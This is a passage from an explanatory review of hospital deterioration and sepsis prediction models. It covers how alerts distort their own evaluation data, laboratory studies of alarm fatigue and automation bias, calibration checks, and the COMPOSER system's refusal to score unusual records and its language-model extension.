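Using one model can also make the records less suitable for training another. In a second simulation, the New York hospitals first used a model for acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When use of the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths changed to survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Its AUC fell only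 from 0.86 to 0.83, so a developer who checked only the AUC could easily miss the problem. Similarly, a successful sepsis alert could weaken a deterioration model that a hospital builds years later.

A third simulation ran both models at once and assumed that acting on one model's prediction made the other's out of date. When staff acted on 10% of correct predictions, about 1% became out of date. When they acted on 75%, more than a quarter did, and the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because a prediction can remain correct after treatment changes. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every score after such a change. Systems that update every 15 or 20 minutes nearly do this, if someone has charted new measurements.

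In all three simulations, the researchers chose how often staff acted and how often their action changed the outcome. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know these figures in advance. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports their advice that developers simulate a model's updating plan separately at each hospital.

### When an alert helps to create the diagnosis

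Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers usually label past cases by checking the records for a rise in the organ-failure score and for orders for cultures and antibiotics, which they take as a sign that a doctor suspected infection. An alert prompts those same orders. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite evidence that the TREWS sepsis alert made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so.

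Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis and another 20 have organ failure from some other cause, such as heart failure. Another 10 patients have sepsis but aren't flagged. Without an alert, doctors wouldn't look for infection in the 20 patients with other causes or record them as septic. If the alert prompts doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 of those 20, the records will count 50 sepsis cases among flagged patients instead of 40. The measured positive predictive value rises from 40% to 50% and the sensitivity from 80% to 83%, although the number of patients who actually have sepsis hasn't changed.

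The two distortions can cancel each other out. If treatment prevented 20 true cases while the alert created 20 false ones, the measured positive predictive value would stay at 40%, and the alert would seem to have had no effect. Vaid and colleagues argue that the first distortion doesn't affect diagnostic models because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. That is true of the disease itself, but a diagnosis inferred from later orders still depends on what the alert led doctors to do.

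Alerts can change a model's inputs as well as its labels. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined BEACON, a deployed model that predicts respiratory failure. Staff ordered tests in 74% of the four-hour windows after an alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. The alarms may not have caused the extra tests, since sicker patients trigger more alarms and need more tests anyway. But BEACON's score depends partly on how recently staff ordered laboratory tests, so an alarm that prompts a test could affect the next score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a feature feedback loop.

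Independent reviewers could decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a proposal to judge clinical warning models this way and to sort alarms by whether they came before, around or after onset. The reviewers would still be reading charts that include orders the alert prompted, and they could review only a sample. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a cheaper method for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to check another model's predictions. It warns that the extracted labels add errors.

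### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A prediction can also come true because doctors act on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves radiotherapy for those likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, so the model's AUC stays high or rises.

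Retraining can make such harm worse. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, an intensive care unit offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant recipient with failing lungs, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the retrained model estimates a zero chance for similar patients.

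Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when an alert directs extra care to high-risk patients, as deterioration alerts do, a fall in AUC can mean two opposite things. If nobody received the extra care before the alert, the fall means that the care helped flagged patients. If everybody received it before and the hospital now gives it only to flagged patients, the fall means that losing it harmed the others. The table applies this to the 1,000 patients. For a system that only flags or doesn't flag, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

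| | No change in care | Alert helps flagged patients | Unflagged patients lose care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total who deteriorate | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity and AUC are almost the same whether the alert prevents 20 deteriorations or causes 10 by crowding out attention to other patients. Positive predictive value distinguishes the two cases here, but both effects could occur on the same ward, and the records would show only the net result.

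The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, that doctors follow its threshold exactly, and that they previously treated either everybody or nobody. On most wards, nurses already check some patients more than others, so a hospital can't infer benefit or harm from a change in AUC alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which some models harmed a group of patients while keeping or improving their AUC, even though the treatment helped patients on average.

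### Silent running and random withholding

Silent running avoids these distortions because staff can't respond to an alert they never see. But it measures a model only before launch. To repeat the measurement later, the hospital would have to switch the alert off for everybody, and patients would lose any benefit. Other live alerts can also affect the records. For example, the records that Chan and colleagues used to assess the Epic score may include treatment prompted by the hospitals' SIRS alerts.

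A hospital can keep measuring a live model by randomly withholding some of its alerts. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients over several months and the hospital withholds the alerts for 200 of them. If 80 of the 200 deteriorate (40%), compared with 160 of the other 800 (20%), then 40% is the model's positive predictive value without the alert's influence. The 20-point difference is the alert's benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points. The records of the 200 patients also contain no orders prompted by their own alerts.

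The ethical objection is serious because 40 of those 200 patients deteriorated when an alert would have prevented it. Withholding alerts from fewer patients would cause less harm but provide less evidence. If 20 of 100 alerts were withheld, the same percentages could occur even if the alerts had no benefit.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that having no withheld group can do more harm than having one, because an outdated or badly retrained score misleads doctors about every patient. They propose a "holdout set" of randomly chosen patients who receive no score and whose records developers use to retrain the model. The set must include patients at every level of risk, whereas the 200 withheld alerts cover only patients above the threshold. Assuming, among other things, that true risks drift over time and that a more accurate score prevents more harm, they find that the total cost grows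 no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large would therefore have at most about four times the total cost.

Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, which helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Giving one woman aspirin doesn't leave less for another, but patients on a ward share nurses. If alerts draw nurses away from patients whose own alerts are withheld, those patients do worse than they would on a ward with no system, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals instead, which reduces this problem but is slow and expensive. But if staff are already too busy to answer every alert, withholding some at random may do little harm, unless staff are good at choosing which alerts to skip.

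### Recording treatment and comparing patients near the threshold

Another remedy is to record who received treatment and include that in the model. In simulations, *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended* (2016) found that ignoring effective treatment can lead to wrong treatment decisions, and that modelling it led to fewer wrong decisions than other methods when the data came from observational studies. But doctors treat the patients who worry them most, which can make an effective treatment look harmful. Suppose they treat 50 of the 100 flagged patients. Without treatment, 36 of those 50 would deteriorate, and treatment halves that to 18. Of the 50 untreated patients, 4 deteriorate. The records then show deterioration in 36% of treated patients and 8% of untreated ones.

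An analyst can correct for this if the records contain whatever made the doctors worry, but a nurse's impression of a patient often isn't in the chart. Vaid and colleagues tried adding an input to their retrained models that showed which patients had already had a prediction acted on, but the models relied too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. Leaving patients with acted-on predictions out of the training records didn't fully solve the problem either, and it removes many of the sickest patients, who are already few. Both methods require a record of each response to an alert, and the notes that Duke's nurses write after each page could supply part of it.

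Feng and colleagues show that data from untreated patients alone can reveal whether a model's calibration has changed. The method works if doctors' treatment choices depend only on the score and other recorded facts, or if the bias in those choices stays constant over time. Growing trust in an alert could change that bias. It could also leave so few high-scoring patients untreated that a real decline in calibration takes longer to detect.

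A hospital can also compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as researchers at Stanford have done with a deterioration alert. With Kaiser Permanente's threshold of 8%, patients at 7.9% and 8.1% are nearly alike, but only those at 8.1% trigger an alert. If they do better, the alert is the likely reason. The hospital doesn't have to withhold any alerts it would otherwise send, but it learns nothing about the alert's effect on patients at 40%, who may benefit more. Even if the alert halved an 8% risk, a study would need about 550 patients on each side of the threshold for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

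Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold would understate the alert's benefit if those just below crossed it at the next calculation, or if staff could see the scores and responded to a 7.9% that triggered no alert. Crowding out would overstate the benefit. If nurses leave patients just below the threshold to visit those just above it, the harm to the first group looks like a benefit to the second.

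## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, silence and automated advice

Most of the models described so far assume that staff respond to alerts in the same way however often earlier alerts were wrong. Psychologists have measured how people's responses change with an alarm's record of errors, mostly by putting students in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Other researchers have given doctors and medical students wrong advice about invented patients.

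### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer proposed in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that people trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means holding back, or attending to something else, while it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside after a page is complying. If she puts off checking on another patient because she has had no page about him, she is relying on the system.

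In a later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer worked out how a rational person would respond. Compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, which falls as false alarms increase. Reliance should depend only on the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases without the problem, which falls as misses increase. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, these values are 14% and 99.5%, so a rational nurse would doubt most alerts but rely heavily on silence.

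If compliance (answering alerts) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent) are separate responses, a hospital that lowers its alert threshold loses some compliance and gains some reliance. If false alarms reduce both, staff will answer alerts more slowly and also keep checking patients the system hasn't flagged. The extra checking takes time, but it could protect the few patients the system misses.

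### Crying wolf

Psychologists call alarm fatigue caused by false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) studied it with 138 students in Florida, who worked on other tasks while alarms went off. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students answered roughly that share of alarms, a habit called probability matching, and about 10% answered all of them or none. The study was published as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995).

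Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the 1,000-patient example, nurses who responded to only 14% of alerts, to match the system's positive predictive value, would reach only about 2 of the 16 deteriorating patients it flagged. A hospital willing to make nine needless checks for each needed one would want nurses to visit every flagged patient.

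Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of bad containers so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

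In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. When only 10% of alarms were true, students responded to about 16% of them in the second half of the session. When 70% or 90% were true, they responded to almost all. Among the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and the remaining three responded to practically all of them.

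Ignoring alarms that were mostly false was a sensible way to earn points, because a missed fault carried the same penalty as a needless response. It would be much less sensible on a ward, where missing a patient who needs help does far more harm than making an unnecessary visit.

### When people can check an alarm

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let students check whether alarms were true. In this second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked almost all of them, and no student ignored as many as nine in ten.

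Frequent false alarms made students more careful, so they made better decisions about alarms when most were false. They were right about 98% of alarms when 10% were true and about 87% when 90% were true, because in the second case they often responded without checking.

But checking took time from the students' other work. Those whose alarms were true half the time or less averaged 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Judging roughly by the scoring, with 10% of alarms true, checking them would gain about 13 points per session block over ignoring them all, while 14 fewer orders would lose 21. This is a laboratory version of crowding out, although the lost work was paperwork and the students could see the loss.

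A nurse can nearly always check an alert by opening the chart or going to the bedside, so the second experiment resembles a ward more than the first. However, her check takes minutes, and she has more to do than the students did. Manzey and colleagues tested these two differences separately. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but students ignored more alarms when they were given a third task. This suggests that the cry-wolf effect on a ward may depend as much on workload as on the alerts, and that clinicians could respond differently to a system on a busy shift than they did when it was tested on a quiet one.

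A nurse's visit to a flagged patient also differs from "compliance" in the laboratory. In the plant, complying meant sending a container for rework without checking it, whereas most alerts on a ward call only for a check. A nurse who assesses a flagged patient and decides that nothing is wrong has responded as intended, but she has still used time that the models of limited capacity are meant to save.

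### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

The plant experiments mostly support Meyer's separation. In the first one, students whose alarms had a negative predictive value of 86%, 93% or 98% all left unflagged containers alone, although the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 50% across these groups. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a similar result from an earlier flight simulation by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens. False alarms were associated with worse monitoring of the aircraft's gauges, while misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants were watching the gauges themselves.

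Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each of the 80 test trials lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

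| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Accuracy (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

In the table, d′ measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and zero means they were guessing. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students responded to the miss-prone alarm as quickly as others responded to a perfect one. False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond to true alarms, and these students also performed worse than those with no alarm.

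False alarms damaged reliance too. Students in the false-alarm group had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, because it never missed a failure. Yet before any alarm sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none. They were evidently looking at the gauge anyway. The miss-prone group's average error was 182, and the difference between it and the false-alarm group's could have been due to chance.

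Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so lower people's trust in the whole system. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012). They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits, half of which contained a 3. A red or green cue came before each image, and feedback after it made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. They measured compliance and reliance by how much each cue changed a student's readiness to report a 3.

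Students relied on the green cue when the positive predictive value was 95% but showed no sign of doing so when it was 75%, although green was right 90% of the time in both groups. Changing the negative predictive value from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with the red cue. Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that the visibility of false alarms, at least as a simple explanation, can't account for the asymmetry. They suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, and so stop relying on a system as soon as they distrust it for any reason. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of misses on compliance.

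Other results favour false alarms over misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, had student pilots track a target while an alarm warned them of possible collisions. Schuler reports that the pilots did better when false alarms outnumbered misses four to one than when the two were equally common. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people watching road scenes ignored both more and less reliable warnings. It also cites a driving experiment in which frequent false alarms had an advantage over perfect warnings. Drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

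Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people did at least two tasks at once. For each 10-point rise in the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. For each 10-point rise in the negative predictive value, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The two increases did not differ clearly. People switched from mostly checking to mostly trusting at a positive predictive value of about 70% for alarms and a negative predictive value of about 60% for silence, but the data on checking came from only three papers for alarms and two for silence.

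Together, these experiments make it likely that misses have little effect on compliance. The effect of false alarms on reliance is less certain. It was clear when nearly half of all alarms were false, but absent in some other tasks with even worse alarms. On a ward, almost every unflagged patient is safe whatever the threshold, so staff would have to distrust the system strongly before they stopped relying on it. If staff behaved like the participants in Schuler's pooled studies, they would check most flagged patients before acting and leave most unflagged ones alone.

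### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to estimate how reliable an alarm must be to help at all. According to Schuler, they used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid. The benefit reached zero when the aid was right about 70% of the time, and below that people did better alone. The aid's reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so many of them were far from this trend.

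A later experiment fits this estimate. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's performance, but the 60% aid did not. Even with good aids, people often do worse than they could. In the experiment with blurred digits, students would have been more accurate if they had ignored the images and followed the cues.

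The 70% figure doesn't apply to hospital alerts, because it counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. In the 1,000-patient example, the system is right for 898 patients, or 90%, although only 14% of its alerts are true. A system that never sent an alert would be right for 98% of the patients. Accuracy of 70% is a modest improvement on guessing when half of all cases are signals, as in many laboratory tasks, but almost any system, even a useless one, reaches it when only 2% are.

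Treating 70% as a minimum positive predictive value would be the opposite mistake, because it would rule out nearly every alert described so far, even those worth answering under the cost rule. No single percentage of correct outputs can show whether a system helps, so a hospital would need to compare patients' outcomes or the work done with and without the system.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

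Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, give reasons to doubt that training and experience protect clinicians from the errors that students make with a chemical plant. They say that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classes a case as normal, and that people are least likely to catch an error when the system is usually right, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

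David Lyell, Enrico Coiera and colleagues measured both forms of automation bias in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated system. In some scenarios the system gave correct alerts about prescribing errors. In others it had no alerts to offer, or it failed by missing a real error and warning about a harmless prescription. Students made an omission error if they did not notice the real error, and a commission error if they accepted the false warning.

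In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts reduced omission errors by about 38% compared with no alert system. The faulty system increased them by about 33%, so students who expected to be warned missed problems they would have found alone. About two-thirds made a commission error. More complex cases and interruptions made no clear difference to automation bias. In the plant experiments, by contrast, extra work made students ignore alarms, but the two studies measured different things. Being busy may stop someone from answering an alarm without making them more likely to believe it.

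The omission result applies directly to unflagged patients, but we probably can't use it to estimate the size of the effect on a ward. A prescriber already has one patient's chart open and is, in effect, asking whether a drug is safe. A nurse has asked no such question when a deterioration system gives no alert. She may not think about the unflagged patient at all, which would make the error more likely, or she may notice the problem on her normal round without any help.

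### Whether explanations protect against wrong advice

Limongi proposes that an alert should display which variables triggered it and how uncertain the estimate is, so that a nurse can exercise judgment instead of obeying or dismissing it. Displaying uncertainty raises its own statistical problems. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of the first idea, displaying the variables, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from US hospitals.

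The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. For some vignettes they also saw a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions, for example by making the model favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw explanations, which were chest X-rays with the regions that influenced the model highlighted. With a biased model, the highlighting could fall on parts of the image unrelated to the disease.

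| | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The harm from wrong predictions was much larger than the benefit from ordinary ones. The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this gain could have been due to chance. The result is evidence against highlighted images as a safeguard. It applies less to a short list of vital signs and laboratory results, which a nurse can compare with the patient in front of her. CONCERN's display of contributing factors is closer to such a list.

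An explanation attached to an alert can help a nurse recognise a false alert, but improving these explanations cannot help staff notice a patient who has no alert. CONCERN lets staff open the factors behind a green icon, but someone has to be curious about that patient first.

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups worked through six written cases with advice from a version of ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into one group's advice on three of the cases.

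The group with flawed advice scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The sample is small, but an effect this large makes it unlikely that a short course reliably protects physicians. Both groups received advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

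### Rare events and competing patients

As Schuler notes, dangerous events are usually much rarer in real life than in laboratory experiments. Half of the trials in the joystick experiment and half of the digit grids contained what students were looking for. The plant experiments were closer to conditions on a ward. When 10% of alarms were true, the stated error rates imply that about 5% of containers were bad, compared with the 2% of patients who deteriorate in the 1,000-patient example. But the alarm went off for about 42 in every 100 containers, nearly four times the share of patients flagged in that example.

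Experiments on cancer screening also use rare targets. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched images on which a computer had marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer of the cancers that were marked, but they relied on the marks too much. *The message matters* describes four experiments in which the computer displayed a message recommending whether to recall the patient. Participants missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall".

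These two studies suggest that people also rely too much on automated systems when targets are rare. They also point to a difference between silence and reassurance. A "No Recall" message and CONCERN's green icon are both explicit assessments of a patient, while Duke's paging system sends nothing about patients below its threshold. If automation bias is strongest when a machine classes a case as normal, a green icon may make a nurse less vigilant than the absence of a page does. None of these experiments compared the two on a ward.

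The plant and joystick experiments, Bliss's work and every study that Schuler pooled gave participants several tasks at once, unlike the digit grids and written diagnostic cases. But the competing work was arithmetic, tracking or something similar, and nobody had to decide which of several patients to see. A student who checks a container knows that it means giving up one or two supply orders, while a nurse who answers an alert may not know which other patient is getting worse or how much harm the delay will do.

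Participants also received feedback about errors that nurses seldom get. In the joystick and digit experiments, students learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the plant experiments, they practised with a buzzer that marked each mistake and then saw a table of the system's true error rates. A nurse on a ward may recognise a false alert within minutes, but may not learn that the system missed a patient who deteriorates on somebody else's shift.

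Successful treatment can distort what nurses learn about alerts as well as what the records show. In the earlier example, treatment halved the number of flagged patients who deteriorated. If a nurse judged alerts by whether patients later deteriorated, and answered them in proportion to how often they seemed correct, she would answer half as many as she would if she knew how often they were actually correct. She would mistake successfully treated cases for false alarms, which would strengthen the cry-wolf effect.

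People may also be slow to notice when a system changes. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an aid whose reliability sometimes changed. People increased their use of the aid only gradually when it improved, and reduced it by a larger amount when it got worse. If nurses respond the same way, a hospital that raises its alert threshold after months of false alerts could wait some time before staff answer the better alerts more readily.

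## Computing uncertainty and showing it to clinicians

Software can estimate the same 20% risk of deterioration for two patients from very different evidence. One has a full set of vital signs and blood tests from the past hour and resembles thousands of patients in the training records. The other has only a pulse and a blood pressure from this morning, and the software has filled in everything else with average values. The clinician gets the same page or coloured icon for both.

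Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to two patients, the first with a detailed record and the second with a sparse one. If the model is well calibrated for both kinds of patient, the threshold rule treats them alike. But new vital signs, which a nurse could easily take, would probably leave the first patient's estimate near 20% and could move the second's to 5% or 50%. If the model is poorly calibrated for patients with sparse records, the second patient's 20% may be wrong.

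### Checking stated risks

To check calibration, an analyst groups past patients by stated risk and compares each group's average stated risk with the share who deteriorated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not. A patient given a 20% risk contributes 0.64 to the average if she deteriorates and 0.04 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better, but they are easy to get when events are rare. On a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate, a model that gave every patient a 2% risk would score about 0.02 without distinguishing between patients at all.

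*Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that uses twelve routine measurements to predict loss of mobility. The model ranked patients well but was poorly calibrated. Its developers corrected the stated risks with isotonic calibration, which adjusts them towards observed frequencies without reversing the order of any two patients. The Brier score fell from 0.174 to 0.083, while the AUC stayed at about 0.80. More than half of the original squared error therefore came from miscalibration rather than poor ranking.

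A check that compares a model's average predicted risk with the overall rate of deterioration can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating. Of the 800 with full records, 15% deteriorate, and of the 200 with sparse records, 40% do. In total, 200 patients deteriorate (120 plus 80), or 20%, so the model passes the check. But a hospital with a 25% threshold would flag none of the 200 patients with sparse records, whose true risk is 40%.

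Analysts can find such errors by repeating the check for each subgroup, including patients with old or missing measurements, but the results are unclear when a subgroup is small. Among 50 patients with a true risk of 20%, chance alone could easily produce from 5 to 16 events.

### How COMPOSER declines to give a score

Calibration describes groups of past patients, while conformal prediction can test whether one new record resembles the records a model was trained on. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of this method in COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis up to 48 hours ahead.

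Every hour, COMPOSER takes a patient's latest vital signs and laboratory results and shrinks the older ones towards the average. A value measured h hours ago gets the weight

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²h/24))),

where the model learns a separate α for each kind of measurement. With α at its starting value of 1, a fresh result counts in full, a day-old result counts for 54% and a two-day-old result for 24%. A neural network then compresses the record into a short list of numbers.

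The software compares this list with two stored sets of examples from the training records, one of hours with sepsis approaching and one of hours without. It measures the similarity between two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. Adding up a record's similarities to all the others and reversing the sign gives its nonconformity score, which is high for an unusual record. The last step is to calculate, for each set,

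p = number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new record / number of stored examples.

If a record's p-value is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" and no risk score. Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples, and 30 of the septic examples and 200 of the non-septic ones are at least as unusual as the record. Its p-values are then 3% and 20%, and COMPOSER gives it a risk score because a record needs to resemble only one set. If the p-values were 3% and 1%, COMPOSER would return "indeterminate".

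A patient can resemble the stored examples closely enough to pass the check and still get a poorly calibrated risk score. COMPOSER declined between 14% and 25% of all hourly records, depending on the cohort, which is more than its 5% cut-off might suggest. The developers chose the stored examples partly for having few missing values and small prediction errors, so ordinary records with many gaps can look unusual beside them.

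Shashikumar and colleagues tested it on data from intensive care units (ICUs) and emergency departments (EDs) at UC San Diego, where they had trained it, and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In the table, the first percentage is a share of patients, and the other two are shares of hourly predictions.

| Cohort | Patients | Septic patients missed | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
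|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego ICU | 3,406 | 8.4% | 38.0% | 98.8% |
| San Diego ICU, later period | 3,596 | 7.7% | 35.5% | 99.0% |
| Emory ICU | 45,812 | 8.7% | 24.3% | 99.1% |
| San Diego ED | 19,807 | 4.4% | 20.1% | 99.5% |
| San Diego ED, later period | 19,945 | 4.0% | 20.8% | 99.5% |
| Emory ED | 330,299 | 9.5% | 13.4% | 99.6% |

The negative predictive values are high mainly because few hours preceded sepsis; a system that never raised an alarm would have scored 94% to 97%. The miss rates are calculated leniently, because one alarm at any hour in the window counts as a detection. The study also excluded patients with no pulse or blood pressure on record when predictions began. These patients are among those for whom an "indeterminate" result would matter most.

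In Emory's ICU, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a plain neural network. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the "indeterminate" label, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements. The two models had almost the same positive predictive value (23.0% against 24.3%), which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop in false alarms unless the study counted alarms differently for the two measures.

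COMPOSER raises no alarm for a patient it declines to score. This happened in 12% to 14% of the hours before sepsis in intensive care and 7% to 10% in the emergency departments. Most of these patients got a score at another hour. In the median cohort, 1.1% of septic patients got no score at any hour in the window, so the system could not have warned anybody about them. According to the paper, it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient without a score differently from one with a low score. The paper suggests sorting unscored patients by how much data is missing and recommending, for example, more laboratory tests.

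### A language model for borderline scores

UC San Diego later put COMPOSER into use in two emergency departments, where fewer patients with sepsis died afterwards, and then added a language model. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined system, COMPOSER-LLM. The language model handles records that score between 0.5 and 0.75, not the indeterminate ones. In that range, COMPOSER has enough familiar data, but most alarms are false.

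For these patients, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model released in 2023, searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever, jaundice or a positive blood culture. It answers yes or no three times for each sign, and the system uses the majority answer. A separate calculator then uses Bayes' rule to rank 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert regardless of the notes.

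The combined system ran silently for six weeks, covering 754 emergency visits. Its sensitivity was 71%, the same as COMPOSER alone, but the positive predictive value rose from 25% to 58% and false alarms fell by three-quarters. In an earlier test, asking the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis gave a sensitivity of only 34%.

The way the study counted alerts probably inflates the 58%. It counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first, even though a lower rank could also trigger an alert. The study also left out patients whose scores never exceeded 0.5, so the reported sensitivity excludes any of them who had sepsis. However, two doctors reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection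 at the time, so a visit might still have been useful.

Clinical notes can settle whether fast breathing comes from sepsis or heart failure, but they help less when nobody has examined the patient. The system may also have to wait for a doctor to write one.

### What each display leaves out

Hospitals can present the same risk in several ways. Each example in the table could describe the patient with the sparse record.

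| Display | What staff might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% in the next 12 hours | How much data lies behind it |
| Interval | 8–45% | Why the range is wide |
| Colour band | Yellow | Whether the patient is near the top or bottom of the band |
| Rank | 4th of 30 | The risk itself, which could be low for everybody on a quiet ward |
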